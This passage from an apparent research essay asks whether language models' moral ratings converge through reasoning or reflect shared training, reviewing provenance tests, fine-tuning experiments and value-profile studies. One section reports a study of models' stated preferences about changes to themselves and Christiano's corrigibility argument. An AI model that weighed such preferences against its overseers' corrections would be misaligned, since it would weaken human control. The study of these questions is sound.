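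In every base model, posts that matched a moral foundation outranked non-matching posts more often than chance, for all five foundations, at the layer where the separation was greatest. The weakest separation was modest, with a reported minimum of 55% where chance would give 50%. The effect of post-training varied by model. It strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B and for sanctity in Mistral-7B, and weakened it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the weakening may come from the method, because Yu and colleagues measured the change at the layer where the base model did best. A post-trained model that separates the foundations equally well at another layer would appear to have got worse.

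These results show that base models already distinguish moral concepts, but not that they reach the same verdicts. A model can tell disloyalty from cruelty without judging either to be worse. Overlapping training text and learned human consensus would both produce this result, so the result doesn't help us choose between those explanations. The same seven pairs could provide a better test. If, after correcting for noise, the assistants' ratings of contested items correlated more strongly with each other than the base models' ratings did, similar post-training aims would be a likely cause.

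Zhang and colleagues, in their study of 106 models' value profiles, set out a regression that separates several causes at once:

$$v_d = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N + \beta_2\,\text{stage} + \beta_3\,\text{family} + \epsilon,$$

where $v_d$ is a model's score on value $d$, $N$ is its number of parameters, and stage is 0 for a base model and 1 for a post-trained one. The paper doesn't print the coefficients. The equation would also miss an important possibility, because it assumes that post-training shifts every family in the same direction. If it raised a value in Llama and lowered it by as much in Qwen, $\beta_2$ could be zero although post-training had changed every model. A separate stage effect for each family would fix this.

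The paper's appendix lists how far 24 models were from the human average before and after post-training. These distances come from a two-dimensional map that distorts them, so small changes mean little. By my count, 11 models ended up closer and 13 further away. The researchers write that Qwen's post-training moves its values almost directly towards people, but only nine of the 18 Qwen models ended up closer. Post-training in general doesn't seem to pull models towards human opinion, at least on these survey questions.

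The study is also relevant to whether models have learned a human consensus. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. If they had learned human opinion accurately, they would have fallen within the human range. A habit of choosing strongly positive answers could have pushed them outside it, so the distance doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in values. The axes are also doubtful, because five language models decided which values each survey question measures, and all five treated the importance of friends as a sign of stimulation and conformity. Wrong labels would change what the distances mean, but they wouldn't explain why models answer so differently from people.

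In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) varied the post-training of a single starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra training on 3,000 synthetic examples about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of helpful answers and another on 5,000 coding examples.

| Model | Animal compassion (30 English items) | General moral reasoning (67 English items) | General moral reasoning (201 items, three languages) |
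|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.2% | 58.0% | Not tested |
| After helpfulness examples | 35.7% | 46.4% | 52.3% |
| After coding examples | 65.2% | 71.9% | 51.2% |

The rise in compassion scores after coding training could have been due to chance, but the fall after helpfulness training was larger than chance would likely explain. On compassion items in languages other than English, the copy trained on coding again scored about 26 points higher than the copy trained for helpfulness, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

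Seawell and colleagues conclude that helpfulness training erodes compassion a model learned earlier. The evidence for erosion would be stronger if they had also fine-tuned a Llama model without the compassion training. General moral reasoning in English differed between the two copies by almost as much as compassion did, so the helpfulness examples may only have taught a style of answer that scores badly, perhaps a shorter one. A single small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did all the scoring. Whatever caused the drop, two copies of the same model ended up almost 30 points apart after fairly light fine-tuning on different material, so a shared origin doesn't guarantee similar moral judgements.

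Both the starting model and the later training therefore matter, but these experiments can't show which matters more, because one ranked words and the other scored essays. A study could train several base models on each of several post-training datasets and collect ratings of contested items from every combination. An analysis of variance would then estimate how much of the variation in ratings comes from the base model, the post-training data and their interaction.

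### Testing for a common ancestor

For models with an unknown history, computer scientists have developed statistical tests of descent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, wanted to find out whether one model is a modified copy of another from their outputs alone. The tester gives both models the same $T$ short prompts and counts how often they produce the same next word or word part:

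$$\mu = \frac{\text{prompts with the same next token}}{T}.$$

No fixed value of $\mu$ proves that one model was derived from another, because unrelated models also agree fairly often. The tester therefore also calculates $\mu$ between the suspected copy and several control models, which are similar in purpose but certainly not its ancestors. The value for the suspected parent has to be higher than the value for every control by a statistically significant margin.

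With $m$ controls, Nikolić and colleagues sort the p-values from smallest to largest and require

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{0.05}{m - k + 1}$$

for every $k$. This correction is stricter than necessary for a single suspected parent. The test already demands success against all the controls, so adding controls makes a false alarm less likely. On two collections with over 600 models in total, none larger than 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the pairs that the test flagged were really parent and copy. It found 80% to 90% of such pairs.

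Two of their precautions carry over to moral ratings. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model continues in the same way. A moral comparison should likewise avoid acts such as torture and charity, which nearly every model would rate the same way. They also choose controls carefully, because using general-purpose models as controls would make any two coding models look related. For moral ratings, the controls should match the suspected parent in capability, release date and type of post-training.

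By this standard, the correlation of 0.80 between A and B in the invented table is not evidence of descent, because A has a higher correlation, 1.00, with the control, C.

Controls provide a floor for agreement, and seed variants can provide a ceiling. Seed variants are models with the same design, data and recipe that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) arranged pairs of models in order of expected similarity: a model with itself, seed variants, a base model with its post-trained version, other members of the same family, and unrelated models. They asked 21 models to judge the grammar of sentences and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched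 those of a close relative.

Song and colleagues also left out sentence pairs on which more than 95% of the models agreed. Human votes are a better basis for leaving out easy moral items.

With both a floor and a ceiling, a similarity $s$ becomes easier to interpret:

$$\text{position} = \frac{s - s_{\text{control}}}{s_{\text{seed}} - s_{\text{control}}}.$$

Suppose controls correlate at 0.40 on contested items and seed variants at 0.85. Two models that correlate at 0.60 are then 44% of the way from the control level to the seed-variant level. A pair near 100% would be about as similar as two models with identical training. That would be remarkable for models from different companies, but it wouldn't show which part of their training they had in common.

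### Shared text can look like descent

The same difficulty affects the provenance test, and Nikolić and colleagues warn that similar training data can cause false alarms. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how large this effect can be. They gave 32 models 250 short prompts that test knowledge. For each prompt, they took the 20 words or word parts that each model favoured most just before its final layer, and calculated how much each pair of models' lists overlapped. They then subtracted the overlap between lists for different prompts, to correct for words that are common whatever the prompt.

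| Relationship | Pairs | Overlap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separately trained | 3 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

Models trained separately on the same data were as similar as a base model and its fine-tuned descendant. The top two rows contain only three pairs each, and those in the first row all come from Pythia, a family of models built with a single recipe. But a shared recipe can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues also compared Pythia with models that other groups had trained on the same text. One set with a quite different design had an overlap with Pythia of 0.43 in final output, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models.

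The similarity also appeared very early. After 0.7% of training, two Pythia models had a corrected overlap of 0.25, although the right answer was among their top 20 words for only 2% of factual prompts. Correct answers therefore can't explain the overlap. It shows that training on the same text can make models alike before they can answer the prompts, which weakens the case for treating similarity as a sign of good reasoning. But these prompts are about facts, and the same may not hold for moral views.

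Similar outputs can suggest that two models share something in their training, but they can't reliably show whether the models descend from the same earlier model or were trained on some of the same text. Telling these apart requires access to the models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the developers' records.

### Shared mistakes and shared habits

Shared mistakes on tests with right answers are another clue, because two models can't arrive at the same wrong answer by both finding the truth. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether models that write alike also fail alike. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them as a computer would compress a file. Compressing two answers together saves space when they share phrases or structure. They repeated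 this with the characters of each answer shuffled and subtracted the result predicted from the shuffled text, to remove the effects of length and letter frequencies.

Pairs of models that differed more on the writing measure chose the same wrong answer less often on ten sets of test questions. With capability and similarity of meaning held fixed, the average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), which corresponds to about 5% of the remaining variation. The correlation weakened to about −0.11 with the strictest measure of meaning. Differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared mistakes once the writing measure was held fixed.

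To address Galton's problem, Tieman and Markou resampled models instead of pairs to get intervals for each set of questions. Their measure doesn't identify the source of the models' shared habits, which could be pre-training, post-training or the way a company runs its model.

The same method would work for moral ratings. Contested items have no wrong answers, but models' ratings can still differ from the human average in the same direction. If models with similar writing styles also tend to share these differences, after controlling for capability, shared training becomes a more likely explanation, because convergent reasoning would not explain why moral views correlate with writing style.

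### Whether moral ratings could serve as a fingerprint

Moral ratings would be a rather poor way to identify which models are related, even though models from the same developer tend to cluster in correlation tables.

Much of the problem is that each rating contains little information. Suppose related models correlate at 0.60 on contested items and controls at 0.45. By Fisher's transformation, a study would need about 180 independent items for this gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, and even then the test would miss the relationship about half the time. Few studies have that many contested items that don't repeat each other. Wu and colleagues had far more data to compare, with 20 words for each of 250 prompts.

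A model's moral views may also be easier to change than the traces left by its pre-training text. If 5,000 examples of helpful answers can lower a compassion score by 25 points, a fine-tuned model's ratings may resemble those of an unrelated model with similar post-training more than those of the model it was fine-tuned from. Ratings might then be better evidence of who did the post-training than of which base model they used.

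One could find out by taking models with known histories, ranking all other models by how similar their deviations on contested items are, and checking where the true relatives rank. Wu and colleagues did this with word lists for five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. The true base was among the two closest matches for all five but came first for only one. In one case, the closest match was another of DeepSeek's five, with a different base but the same teacher. If word lists can only narrow the search to a few candidates, moral ratings probably won't do much better. They could support a suspicion of distillation, but I wouldn't accuse a company of copying on that basis.

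### The case for convergence

The argument for convergent values starts from subjects in which reasoning settles questions. Capable models agree on a proof largely because the proof is valid. Moral judgement involves reasoning too. People abandon a moral view when they notice that it contradicts another or depends on a false belief, and a better reasoner should notice this more often. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar normative beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, had reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

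Some of the evidence is consistent with the idea that better reasoning leads models to agree. In the study by Scherrer and colleagues, the models that agreed closely on ambiguous dilemmas were strong ones from three developers. Mazeika and colleagues reported utility convergence, which also fits this idea. However, the three developers had broadly similar aims for their assistants, so neither result shows whether the agreement came from better reasoning or from similar post-training.

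Paul Christiano made a related argument in the essay *Corrigibility* (2017). He argued that an AI that really wants its users to stay in control would help them correct its remaining faults, so a system that starts close enough to good behaviour would move closer, like a ball rolling into a basin. *Is friendly AI an attractor?* looked for a similar tendency in 22 models' preferences among changes to themselves.

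In that test, the correlation between stated preferences and how well aligned the change was ranged from 0.62 to 0.72 for Anthropic's models and was 0.037 for xAI's Grok 4.1. Squared, these correlations mean that alignment accounts for 38% to 52% of the variation in the preferences of Anthropic's models and 0.1% for Grok 4.1. Grok 4.1 was among the stronger models of its time, so capability alone evidently doesn't produce this preference. A difference in developers' aims explains the gap more easily. Galton's problem also applies here, because Anthropic's models are related to one another and so count as closer to one case than to several.

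A defender of convergence can reply that convergence is a claim about where long reflection ends, and preferences stated in a short test aren't the result of long reflection. That is fair, but then agreement between today's models on similar tests isn't evidence for convergence either. Another reply is that Grok 4.1 may have started outside the basin. This preserves Christiano's argument, which requires a good enough start, but abandons the idea that capable reasoners reach the same values wherever they start.

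The results from reward models look like further evidence against convergence. Christian and colleagues compared post-trained Llama and Gemma models directly, and in all 21 pairings Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love". The gap generally grew with model size, but this may partly reflect how they scored it. Their score multiplies the log ratio of two models' probabilities for a word by the average of those probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.10. If they are 0.3 and 0.6, it is 0.31, although the ratio is the same. Larger models that concentrate on fewer answers would therefore show a larger gap even if their values differed no more.

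There is also an objection in principle to expecting values to converge. In the LessWrong post *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that for any argument, some possible mind wouldn't be persuaded by it. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis similarly holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The natural reply is that developers train models on human writing, which is full of moral argument, so the models may well respond to such argument. I find this plausible, but it makes convergence depend on shared text. Agreement between models would then partly repeat what people have already worked out, and wouldn't independently confirm it.

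### What would favour convergence

The best evidence for convergent values would be agreement on contested items among capable models trained on different data and with different aims. To illustrate why, the invented figures below give the correlation that each explanation might predict between two models' deviations from the human average, if it were the only cause of agreement and the models had no common ancestor.

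| What the two models share | Overlapping text | Similar aims | Human consensus | Convergent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and aims | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Text only | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Aims only | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Nearly all published comparisons belong in the top row, where three of the four explanations predict the same thing. Only the bottom row distinguishes convergence from the other three. Convergence also predicts that the correlation in that row rises with capability, and that models trained to hold opposite views move towards each other when given time to reason. If they did so only when an argument appealed to something their developers had trained into both, similar aims would again be the better explanation.

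The bottom row is hard to fill because text in different languages still contains many of the same moral ideas, and recent web pages include the outputs of other models, so new models can learn from old ones without anyone intending it. Researchers could train models on separate collections of text, divided by period and region, for example. But the models they could afford to train this way would be much weaker than the ones the claim is about, so disagreement between them would be weaker evidence against convergence than agreement would be for it.
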